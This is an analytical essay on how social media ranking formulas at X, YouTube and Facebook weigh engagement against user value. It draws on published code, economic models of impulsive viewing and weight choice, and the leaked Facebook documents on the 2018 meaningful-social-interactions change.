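The August formula clearly includes the "user-seconds" part of Musk's stated aim of "unregretted user-seconds". It gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so thirty seconds add 0.12, which is more than a 20% chance of a like adds. JOPR warns against treating such sums as an exchange rate, since the real effect depends on how much the predictions vary from post to post. Still, including viewing time is a change from 2023, when the Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter for apparently not predicting how long people would pause on a post. The institute had argued that a system that rewards pausing will spread trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

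The published weights for X's ranking count the time people spend but mostly leave out whether they regret it. Foreground Digital lists twenty weights, and none is for a predicted answer to a question such as "was this worth your time?" The closest are the four penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. These capture regret only when people act on it, and most people who waste an evening on a feed don't report anybody. X does seem to survey its users, because JOPR found that the feed reserves its twelfth slot for a survey when there is one. X may use the answers to judge launches. It may also have a survey term that the list omits, since JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the code and Mick counts 31 scores in a later version.

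### Were the updates monthly?

X missed its four-weekly schedule for the first seven months. On 15 May the repository's history showed only two commits (saved sets of changes), one of which was the January release. Unless X had merged several updates into one, it had published nothing in February, March or April. The next major release came 90 days after the one in May.

X has done much better at publishing updates since August. Mick records new values for the "not interested" penalty in late September, mid-October, early November and around the start of December, and by late November was reading a new release roughly every week. X has still only partly kept its promise to include advertising. The code shows how X fits ads between posts, but *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists the ads auction among the omissions.

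### YouTube's two papers

YouTube's engineers have explained their objectives in more depth than X has, but without giving the numbers. Their papers are now most useful as a historical record of how the meaning of a "good" recommendation changed.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a ranking model that predicted how long someone would watch a video if YouTube showed it to them. They rejected ranking by clicks because it promotes deceptive videos that people open and then abandon. Their method was to train the model on past cases of showing a video to a user, with a weight on each case. A case where the user clicked counted in proportion to the seconds watched, and a case with no click counted as one. A model trained in this way learns the odds

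**odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)**

where *N* is the number of times YouTube showed the video, *k* is the number of clicks and *Tᵢ* is the viewing time after each click. Because most people don't click on most videos, *k* is small compared with *N*, and the odds come close to the average viewing time each time YouTube shows the video.

In an invented example, YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 100 clicks and people watch for 30 seconds on average, which gives odds of 3,000 ÷ 900, or about 3.3. The second gets 40 clicks but people watch for 200 seconds on average, which gives 8,000 ÷ 960, or about 8.3. The second scores much higher despite getting fewer clicks, because its total viewing time is longer. This protects viewers from misleading thumbnails, but not from a video that keeps them watching and leaves them feeling worse.

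*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a system that predicted both engagement, including clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, including likes and the ratings people gave to recommendations. The two can conflict, and a single network trained on both may do worse at each. The engineers therefore built a network with several sub-networks, called experts, and each prediction used its own mixture of them. They combined the predictions by weighted multiplication and tuned the weights by hand.

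YouTube's formula included predicted satisfaction as a weighted term, which is the most direct way a promise can affect a ranking. The paper doesn't disclose the weight, so a reader can't tell whether satisfaction often outweighed viewing time or only decided the order of videos with otherwise similar scores.

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only four and five stars as "valued watchtime", and predicts how everyone else would answer. Today YouTube tells creators that its recommendations aim to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The 2019 design is consistent with that aim, but it is not evidence of what the current system does. The technology has also changed. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025)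 describes Google's work on finding candidate videos with a pretrained language model.

### What stays hidden

In 2023 Musk said that publishing the code would be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but would lead to rapid improvement in the recommendations and, he hoped, earn people's trust, according to *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*. In August 2026 Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, invited outsiders to submit improvements. X also began to let people who post at least ten times a month download a record of any labels it has put on their account or posts. No other large platform has shown its working weights as X did in its August release.

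Researchers' main reservation is still that a trained model, rather than readable code, now selects the posts. In 2023 readers could at least see which facts went into the model. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research adds that Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear. *What's missing* reports that the August release omits the live model's trained weights, the instructions X gives to the language model that labels posts, and the method for building each user's history. Without these, outsiders can't use the published ranker to reproduce anyone's actual feed.

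A change to a model can also reorder feeds while every weight in the formula stays the same. The viewing-time and reading models that Musk announced in October could do this, though IBTimes UK called their effect uncertain.

Some live settings remain private too. In November X added labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, which would weaken the incentive in the worked example, at least for posts with that label. Mick found that X now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed, but that the setting that turns the rule on is not in the public code. Mick suspects the rule is on. That seems likely, since X would otherwise have little reason to look up the labels, but X could settle the question by publishing that one setting.

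Published code and papers include almost no launch metrics, the measures firms use to decide whether to release a change. The code Twitter released in 2023 was a partial exception. It contained labels for whether an author was Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels to check how changes affected each group, not to rank posts, and the company soon deleted them. The code did not show what results would have stopped a launch.

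Firms have a fair reason to withhold some details. Twitter said in 2023 that it had aimed for the "highest possible degree of transparency" but excluded code that would help bad actors, according to Social Media Today. Ordinary marketers also adapt to what firms publish. Two days after the August release, Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people would forward, because copying a link had the largest positive weight. By December the code referred to a check for "copy link bait". Once people write posts to prompt a heavily weighted action, that action becomes a poorer sign of what readers value, and the firm has to change the formula again.

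The most basic doubt is whether the public code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That comparison would be more useful than another code release, provided the reviewers could see the live settings and the trained model. In *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, Hutchinson (2026) was wary of the promise because X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

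## Why optimising engagement can depart from what people value

Anyone can now look up how much weight X gives a reply relative to a like, but no one can tell from those weights whether people are better off when the formula works as intended. Ranking purely by engagement could still serve users well if people engage most with what they value. Economists and computer scientists have built models to work out when that is true. Researchers can't determine from these models how far any real feed departs from what people value, but they can use them to identify what they would have to measure.

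### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do.

In a model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts first to each item. With probability *p*, the item appeals to it and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with a bowl of crisps.

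The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability *q*. Once the interest has gone, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. This gives

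**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)**

If the net utility of a visit would be negative, the user stays away.

Take an invented case where W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. The reflective self wants five items and gains 1 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
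|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None: the user stays away | 0 |

At the most engaging setting, use has doubled, but the user is exactly as well off as someone who never opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing that varies. If the app becomes any more moreish, the user quits. The firm would see a run of successful A/B tests and then lose a heavy user without knowing why.

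If the platform had instead kept *p* at zero and raised *q* to 0.9, sessions would also have reached ten items, but net utility would have been 10. A firm that measures only session length can't distinguish between these two cases.

More moreish content isn't always worse for the user, because people may also enjoy it more. Suppose value (*v*) rises with moreishness (*p*), so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Net utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* approaches 0.55, and falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.90, when sessions are 14.5 items long. A firm that maximised session length would pass the point of highest net utility without noticing.

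Optimising engagement can serve people badly even when impulse plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap and could learn how from two short videos worth 4 each, with a net utility of 6. A drawn-out series might instead hold their interest for five videos worth 1.5 each, with a net utility of 2.5. The series gets more engagement but provides less utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, it is either more moreish or it holds interest for longer while being worth less per item.

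Musk's goal of "unregretted user-seconds" would deal with moreishness but not with padding. In the model, the viewer regrets none of the five videos, since each was worth a little more than the alternative. The series would therefore score higher even if unregretted time were measured perfectly.

The model favours the platform in one respect, because it assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be like. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that what a user watches today doesn't change what they want tomorrow.

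A firm could estimate how moreish its content is by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. The firm could also insert a reminder to take a break. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who are merely hooked will tend to leave. Firms have this evidence or could easily collect it, but outsiders mostly can't.

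### Choosing the weights

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) ask which weights in a scoring formula would serve users best. In their model, two producers compete for one user, who would on reflection value one producer's item more. The platform ranks the two items by the usual weighted sum, and the best weights most often put the item the user values more first.

Three properties of a behaviour matter:

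- Value-faithfulness is how much more the user tends to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Likes are more faithful than clicks, because people click on all sorts of things.
- Noise is the variance of the prediction, which is usually larger for behaviours with little past data.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a producer to provoke the behaviour without improving the item.

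The best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

**weight on a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance**

Suppose a firm predicts both clicks and whether people would say an item was worth their time. In invented units, the survey answer is three times as faithful to what people value (6 against 2), but its predictions have nine times the variance (9 against 1). The rule divides faithfulness by variance, so clicks get a weight of 2 and the survey gets 0.67, even though the survey is the better sign of value. These weights put the better item first about 98% of the time, compared with 94% when weighting by faithfulness alone and 92% when using either signal on its own.

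A firm may give a survey prediction a small weight because the prediction is noisy, rather than because the firm ignores what its users tell it. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 to Cunningham and colleagues, which suggests that such predictions can be very noisy. But the noise is partly the firm's choice, because it could pay for more survey answers.

A less intuitive result is that how easily producers can game a behaviour does not affect which weights are best for users. Both producers put the same effort into provoking the rewarded behaviours, so their efforts cancel out and the ranking stays the same. Ease of gaming does matter to the producers, who spend effort without improving their rank and would prefer the firm to reward behaviours that are hard to fake.

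I would not lean on this result for real platforms, where its assumptions are doubtful.

It assumes that manipulation takes both producers the same effort and leaves the item's value unchanged. But a clickbait farm can probably manipulate with less effort than a newspaper can, and a post rewritten to make people copy its link may be worse to read.

Milli and colleagues tested their rule on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued each other reaction by how closely it tracked "love". For 2017, they calculated weights from each month's data and used them to rank the next month's widely viewed links. Their weights produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own, which gave a like a weight of 1 and every other reaction 5. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from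 better-quality sites, though the rule wasn't designed to achieve either. The test shows that noise matters in practice. It is weaker evidence about value, because they assumed that "love" represents value and nobody saw the links in the new order.

### A pledge written as a limit

Neither model contains a promise. The simplest way to add one is to let the firm maximise engagement as long as harm stays below a limit. Suppose post *i* gets a share *xᵢ* of all views, and each view brings engagement *eᵢ* and harm *hᵢ*. The firm's problem is to

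**maximise Σ xᵢeᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢhᵢ ≤ L**

where *L* is the promised limit. The standard method, due to the mathematician Lagrange, puts a price *μ* (zero or more) on harm and adds the unused part of the limit to the objective:

**Σ xᵢeᵢ + μ(L − Σ xᵢhᵢ) = Σ xᵢ(eᵢ − μhᵢ) + μL**

The final term is the same whichever posts the firm shows, so the firm does best by ranking posts on **eᵢ − μhᵢ**. The pledge becomes a negative weight on harm in the scoring formula. The penalty *μ* is the engagement the firm gives up to avoid one more unit of harm. At the solution, μ(L − Σ xᵢhᵢ) = 0, so either harm is exactly at the limit or the penalty is zero.

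In another invented example, post A gets 10 comments and upsets 1 viewer per 100 views, and post B gets 16 comments and upsets 4. The firm divides the views between them:

| Limit on upset viewers per 100 views | Share of views for A | Comments | Viewers upset | Penalty (comments per upset viewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 12 | 2 | 2 |

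The penalty is 2, which is B's 6 extra comments divided by its 3 extra units of harm. With that penalty, both posts score 8, and the firm can mix them to meet the limit.

A limit of 5 has the same effect as no limit, because the most engaging ranking upsets only 4 viewers. A firm with that limit could truthfully say that it caps harm while showing the same feed as a firm that had promised nothing. The limit would still restrict the ranking if harm later rose above it. Most of the platforms' pledges contain no number, so they do not provide even that protection.

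The penalty of 2 is the kind of exchange rate that Jensen said managers lack when told to serve every group. A firm could publish either the penalty or the limit. The limit is the safer promise for users, because total harm can grow under a fixed penalty whenever harmful posts become more engaging. Guardrail metrics protect users less than a limit on the level of harm if they apply only to each launch's change. Dozens of launches could each add too little harm for a test to detect, with no limit on the total.

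A firm can also apply a limit to each recommendation instead of to the average. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose this for apps that suggest places to go. Their system recommends a place only if the chance that the trip will leave the user no worse off exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it recommends nothing, however high the predicted engagement.

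### What a lower-carbon ranking costs

Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, measured a trade-off of this kind for online shopping. They used Amazon reviews in three product categories and three standard recommendation models. Each model chose 100 candidates per shopper, and a second step re-ranked them by

**score = (1 − λ) × predicted engagement − λ × estimated carbon footprint**

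with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty on carbon per unit of engagement is therefore λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0 the order doesn't change, and at λ = 1 only carbon counts.

They then measured how far the average footprint of the top ten products could fall if ranking quality dropped by no more than 5%. They based quality on how high the list placed a product that the shopper later reviewed. In Home and Kitchen, all three models allowed cuts of over 80%. In Electronics, one model allowed a cut of 86.3% and another only 7.6%. As λ rose, quality stayed nearly flat for two of the models, then fell sharply.

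How much a firm gives up by keeping a promise depends heavily on its catalogue and model. Where shoppers have many close substitutes, a firm can promise a lot without giving up much. A firm that has never tried a small penalty in its ranking doesn't know whether keeping its promise would mean giving up a lot.

These cuts are in the estimated footprints of the listed products, not in actual emissions. A language model estimated most of the footprints from product descriptions, using examples from a catalogue of 866 assessed products, and in a test its estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.52 with known values. No shopper saw the new lists. The value of λ is also hard to interpret by itself, because Vestrum and colleagues scaled footprints by the extremes of the catalogue, so a few products with very high footprints can leave all the others with similar scaled values.

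Pursuing a social goal sometimes improves a ranking. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjusted recommendations for readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet towards a chosen mix of topics. The ranking predicted readers' behaviour better than before when the target was the mix that editors had put forward, but generally worse when the target was an equal share for every topic. In theory, adding a constraint can never raise the best achievable score, but real models are imperfect, and the editors' choices may have contained information that the model had missed.

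### What counts as value

Suppose someone spends an hour one evening watching videos that mock the other political party. The hour was valuable by *revealed preference*, because they chose it over everything else they could have done. It may not have been valuable by *considered preference*, if they would have said beforehand that ten minutes was plenty. Its value for their *wellbeing* depends on how it affects their life, such as whether they slept badly afterwards. None of these three standards includes the *effects on others*, such as the people in the videos or the neighbours who vote for that party.

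Most ranking systems start from revealed preference because they record behaviour. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that prediction adds a further bias, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. A system built for accuracy will therefore favour them even before anyone decides how to weight different signals. Lerman proposes a framework rather than reporting new data, but draws on experiments in which engagement ranking amplified divisive content and lowered users' satisfaction.

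Considered preferences are also an imperfect guide to what people value. People may tell a survey what they would like others to think they want, and someone who is tired after work may be right to want something trivial. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Even so, they warn against minimising regretted use, since people who never open the app have none. In the example where more moreish content was also more enjoyable, the best setting for the user included about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

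*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of what to optimise as a value alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system act on the values of whoever it acts for. A feed could be acting for the user, the firm or the public, and a formula that suits one may not suit the others. Measurement alone can't settle whose values should count, and *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes a similar point about numbers.

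That article warns that a measure of the risk to public debate can look objective while removing political decisions from democratic control. It recommends involving the people affected, for instance by asking them which of two posts should rank higher.

### Steering by community wellbeing

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes that firms judge their systems by measures governments already use. The OECD's Better Life Index, for example, covers life satisfaction, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Some of these measures describe a community as a whole and can't be calculated by adding up its members' satisfaction.

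The firm first decides who the community is, which may include people who never use the product, and gives them a say in the measure. It then finds a stand-in that it can collect often enough, makes it a target for the team that runs the system, and possibly adds it to the ranking formula. It keeps checking the results and changes the measure when people learn to game it or conditions change. Stray emphasises the team target because it might lead the team to a remedy, such as a chronological feed, that works better than a new formula.

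Stray doesn't think giving users more controls would be enough, even if everyone used them, because choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result for everyone.

The main difficulty is attribution, because a town's life satisfaction changes for many reasons and nobody can say how much one post contributed. A firm might therefore know total harm but have no *hᵢ* to put in the constraint. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* also finds existing measures of collective wellbeing hard to estimate from the data platforms have in real time. Community measures therefore seem better suited to team goals and long holdout tests than to scoring individual posts. They can also mislead; Stray notes that a fall in measured polarisation might only mean that minority voices had gone quiet.

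Stray regarded Facebook's 2018 change and YouTube's satisfaction surveys as early steps in this direction, but found no record that either firm had consulted the people it meant to help, and no public evaluation of the results. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a shorter version of the argument, concedes that many people will find it troubling for companies to manage human happiness by numbers. It replies that large-scale optimisation is already under way, and that ignoring its effects would not improve them.

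### The case for engagement

Engagement is evidence of value because people give up time for it, whereas a survey answer takes almost no effort. It is also plentiful, so predictions of it are less noisy, which should count in its favour under the theory of weights. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

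Defenders can add that a firm that wants people back next year must avoid wasting their time. YouTube once stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos. Watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks but above its old level after three months, according to Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, whom Stray quotes.

The two-selves model supports the defence when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement then gives users nearly the best result available. With *p* at most 0.1 and values within 0.05 of 2, a user whose best session is five items long loses at most about 0.7 out of a possible total of about 5. A library of lectures might meet these conditions, but an endless feed of short videos on every subject probably doesn't.

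The need to retain users protects them less than it seems to, because people in the model leave only when a visit has negative value to them. The engagement-maximising platform reduces their welfare to zero, the lowest level at which they still visit.

The protection is better when users differ. Suppose there are two users with the values used in the table, except that the second has better alternatives, with a *W* of 1.5. The second user will quit once *p* passes 0.63. A firm that measures total use will stop there, because it would lose more use from the second user quitting than it could gain from the first, and the first user keeps a net utility of 3.3. A firm that measures only session length among the people who visit will raise *p* to 0.83 and lose the second user. The protection therefore works better when firms track how many people come back than when they track minutes per visit.

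Personalisation weakens this protection. If the firm can set a different *p* for each user, it can push each of them to their own limit, leaving both with nothing. People with few alternatives, such as those whose friends are all on one platform, can be pushed furthest. Retention also doesn't reflect harm to people who don't use the platform, since they have no account to close.

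## Leaked documents on Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In 2018 Facebook adopted a new ranking metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave points to comments, reactions and reshares. The company was trying to turn Zuckerberg's promise about time well spent into a number that engineers could increase. Its staff then spent several years studying how far engagement and value diverge on a real platform, which we can't learn from the models above.

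Outsiders know what happened with Facebook's 2018 ranking change because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, copied internal documents before leaving in May 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them that September to reconstruct the change in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Haugen's lawyers gave the documents to the securities regulator and, in redacted form, to Congress, and 17 news organisations then obtained the redacted copies. The collection contains more than 1,300 documents, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

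### How the points worked

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people kept writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never established why, though they later suspected that video and other professional content was partly responsible. They feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The company therefore had a business reason to favour conversation, in addition to the wellbeing research that Zuckerberg cited in public.

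Staff built the first version of MSI in little over a month, according to Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. This second method values a comment for getting its recipient to post again, which Facebook users were doing less, rather than for how meaningful the comment is.

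The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as love, haha or angry | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

These figures come from Metz, who quotes the launch note directly. Some figures differ in other reports. Hagey and Horwitz list an RSVP at 30, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for a plain comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. In the launch note, a comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words), whether it was an insult or a congratulation. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video.

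Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, and a stranger's angry reaction earned 1.5. The news reports don't give the multiplier for friends, but if friends' interactions counted in full, a friend's like earned 1 point, less than either of these.

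On that assumption, the type of action could change the points thirtyfold, but closeness only about threefold. Yet in Facebook's own survey, people found more meaning in *whom* they interacted with than in the type of interaction. So a metric meant to bring friends and family closer could reward a busy argument among strangers. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

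The ranking system favoured posts it predicted would produce more of these points, and the News Feed team took MSI as its goal. Facebook had therefore put a version of its promise into both the ranking and the team's targets, which is more than most firms have been shown to do.

### What staff found

In tests from August 2018, the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook daily had mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had got worse.

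Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned they would. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46% in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. Facebook's staff were more worried by complaints about which posts still did well. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook to say that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. His example was a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

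Peretti had an obvious commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern in the data that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a provocative article might attract both negative comments and clicks under any ranking. Still, it suggests that publishers would lose few clicks by annoying people.

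In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties. One unnamed Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard much the same in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity.

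Facebook's usual A/B tests could hardly have detected a change in the tone of political parties' posts. A party writes the same posts for everyone, so the change would reach both test groups equally. Interviews were a sensible way to look for it.

If every party turns negative, the order of their posts may barely change, but users see nastier posts. The model by Milli and colleagues leaves out this harm.

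Outside data only loosely support the complaints. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found a large rise in engagement with local Republican groups after the change, even though their Democratic counterparts posted more often. The study measured engagement rather than hostility. Its finding fits poorly with the view of Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's 2016 digital strategist, who told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

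By late 2019 Facebook's researchers were focusing on particular signals. One wrote that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. In a December report, another wrote that people who commented to express dissatisfaction didn't realise the system counted this as meaningful engagement and would show them more of the same. The researcher also noted that "haha" on a serious post is seen as an insult in Myanmar. But Facebook then gave every reaction emoji the same weight.

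### Lower weights for anger

Facebook did change the metric in response to such findings:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The angry reaction falls from 5 points to 1.5 |
| Spring 2020 | Predicted downstream reshares and comments lose their boost on civic and health posts |
| September or October 2020 | The angry reaction falls to 0, with deleted and single-character comments also due to stop counting |
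| February 2021 | Facebook starts testing less political content for a small share of users in the US and Canada |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

The first reduction cut the angry reaction's value by 70%, which still left it worth more than a like. CBS News reports that the value was cut to zero in September 2020, but Metz found a staff post from 15 September that planned this for about 1 October.

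The July proposal for that cut is notorious because its author had asked the communications department whether to choose 0 or 0.5, "to see if one is more externally defendable". This is good evidence that public relations influenced the final number, but weaker evidence that it was the reason for the cut, since both options were far below the existing 1.5 and researchers had been criticising the weight for months.

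Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero was also a narrow fix, because an angry five-word comment could still earn a post up to 30 points.

### The proposal to drop downstream reshares

Reshares caused the most concern. Researchers had written that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content" were unusually common among them. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Harmful posts could otherwise go viral before Facebook caught them.

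Staff later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI. It estimated how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares, and moved posts with high estimates up the feed. So Facebook could show someone a post partly because strangers further down the chain might comment on it or share it, even if the person seeing it would get little from it.

In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change more widely.

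In an April 2020 memo, Stepanov told colleagues about the meeting: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Staff could reduce harm as long as engagement did not fall materially, which reverses the kind of pledge modelled in the previous section, where a firm pursues engagement as long as harm stays under a limit.

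Zuckerberg could have believed that defending MSI meant defending Facebook's promise, since MSI was officially the measure of meaningful contact between people, though staff had by then been writing for well over a year that it also rewarded outrage. The reports of the memo don't include how much the wider fix would have reduced MSI or what counted as "material", so we can't calculate the reduction he was unwilling to accept. We also have only Stepanov's account of the conversation.

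Facebook had been more flexible about MSI when it threatened growth. In April 2018 staff found that relying on it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mix of MSI and more video, although Zuckerberg had presented the change as a move away from passive viewing. Perhaps people in those countries preferred video. Even so, when the metric conflicted with daily use, staff chose daily use. In early 2019 the ranking team also concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits. I think this is the strongest evidence of priorities in the documents, because it shows that the team wanted MSI to increase visits.

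Facebook continued to consider dropping downstream reshares for all content after that meeting. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, announces a month-long test in most of the countries where the company saw the highest risk of violence, excluding the US. The test would cover three groups, together 3% of users, with another 1% as a control. For one group, Facebook would remove the downstream prediction for all posts. For another, it would slow fast-moving reshares, and for the third, it would demote posts two or more reshares from the original.

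The team's reasoning points to a weakness in the 2020 fix, which relied on a classifier (a model that sorts posts by type) to recognise civic posts. The classifier missed many of them in at-risk countries. Limits on virality that ignore a post's subject avoid this problem. The team also thought such limits would be easier to defend, because Facebook would not be judging individual posts. But the team intended them for crises, and planned to measure their effect on MSI and visits as well as on inflammatory content.

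### Facebook's replies

In a note reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, Zuckerberg defended the change mainly by saying that Facebook showed fewer viral videos knowing that people would spend less time on the service. He asked whether a company focused on profits over people would do that.

The documents partly support him. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. But Metz describes a November 2019 research note that credits MSI with increasing daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, or if staff used different baselines. Either way, Facebook sacrificed little by losing total minutes if more people came back each day and revenue rose.

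Facebook also argued that it had not caused society's divisions. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, pointed out that US polarization began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. These are reasonable points against anyone who calls Facebook the main cause, but the researchers claimed only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that parties and publishers responded by making more of them. Facebook conceded part of this in the memo, saying the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It added that polarizing content also circulates on WhatsApp, which has no ranking. This shows that such content can spread without ranking, but ranking could still make it spread further.

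The remaining reply was that the leak gave a partial picture. On an October 2021 earnings call, Zuckerberg described the coverage as a coordinated effort to "selectively use leaked documents", as Democracy Now! (2021) reported. Haugen did choose what to copy, and she had worked on a team that looked for problems, so research on harm is probably overrepresented. Journalists then chose what to quote. Even the public archives have gaps. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list a five-part series of staff notes on MSI, but Gizmodo withheld two of the parts as too sensitive. The Journalist's Resource describes a separate searchable archive of more than 800 of the documents, open to anyone who registers, so readers can at least check quotations in context. Facebook holds the rest and could publish any that it thinks would correct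 the picture.

### Intent, knowledge and effect

Leaked documents are most useful as evidence of what a company knew and when. A dated memo proves that someone at the company had made a finding by that date. According to Stepanov's account, the chief executive had been told about the reshare problem by April 2020, so Facebook could not plausibly deny knowing about it after that. But the finding might still be wrong, and a researcher's memo is not the company's considered view.

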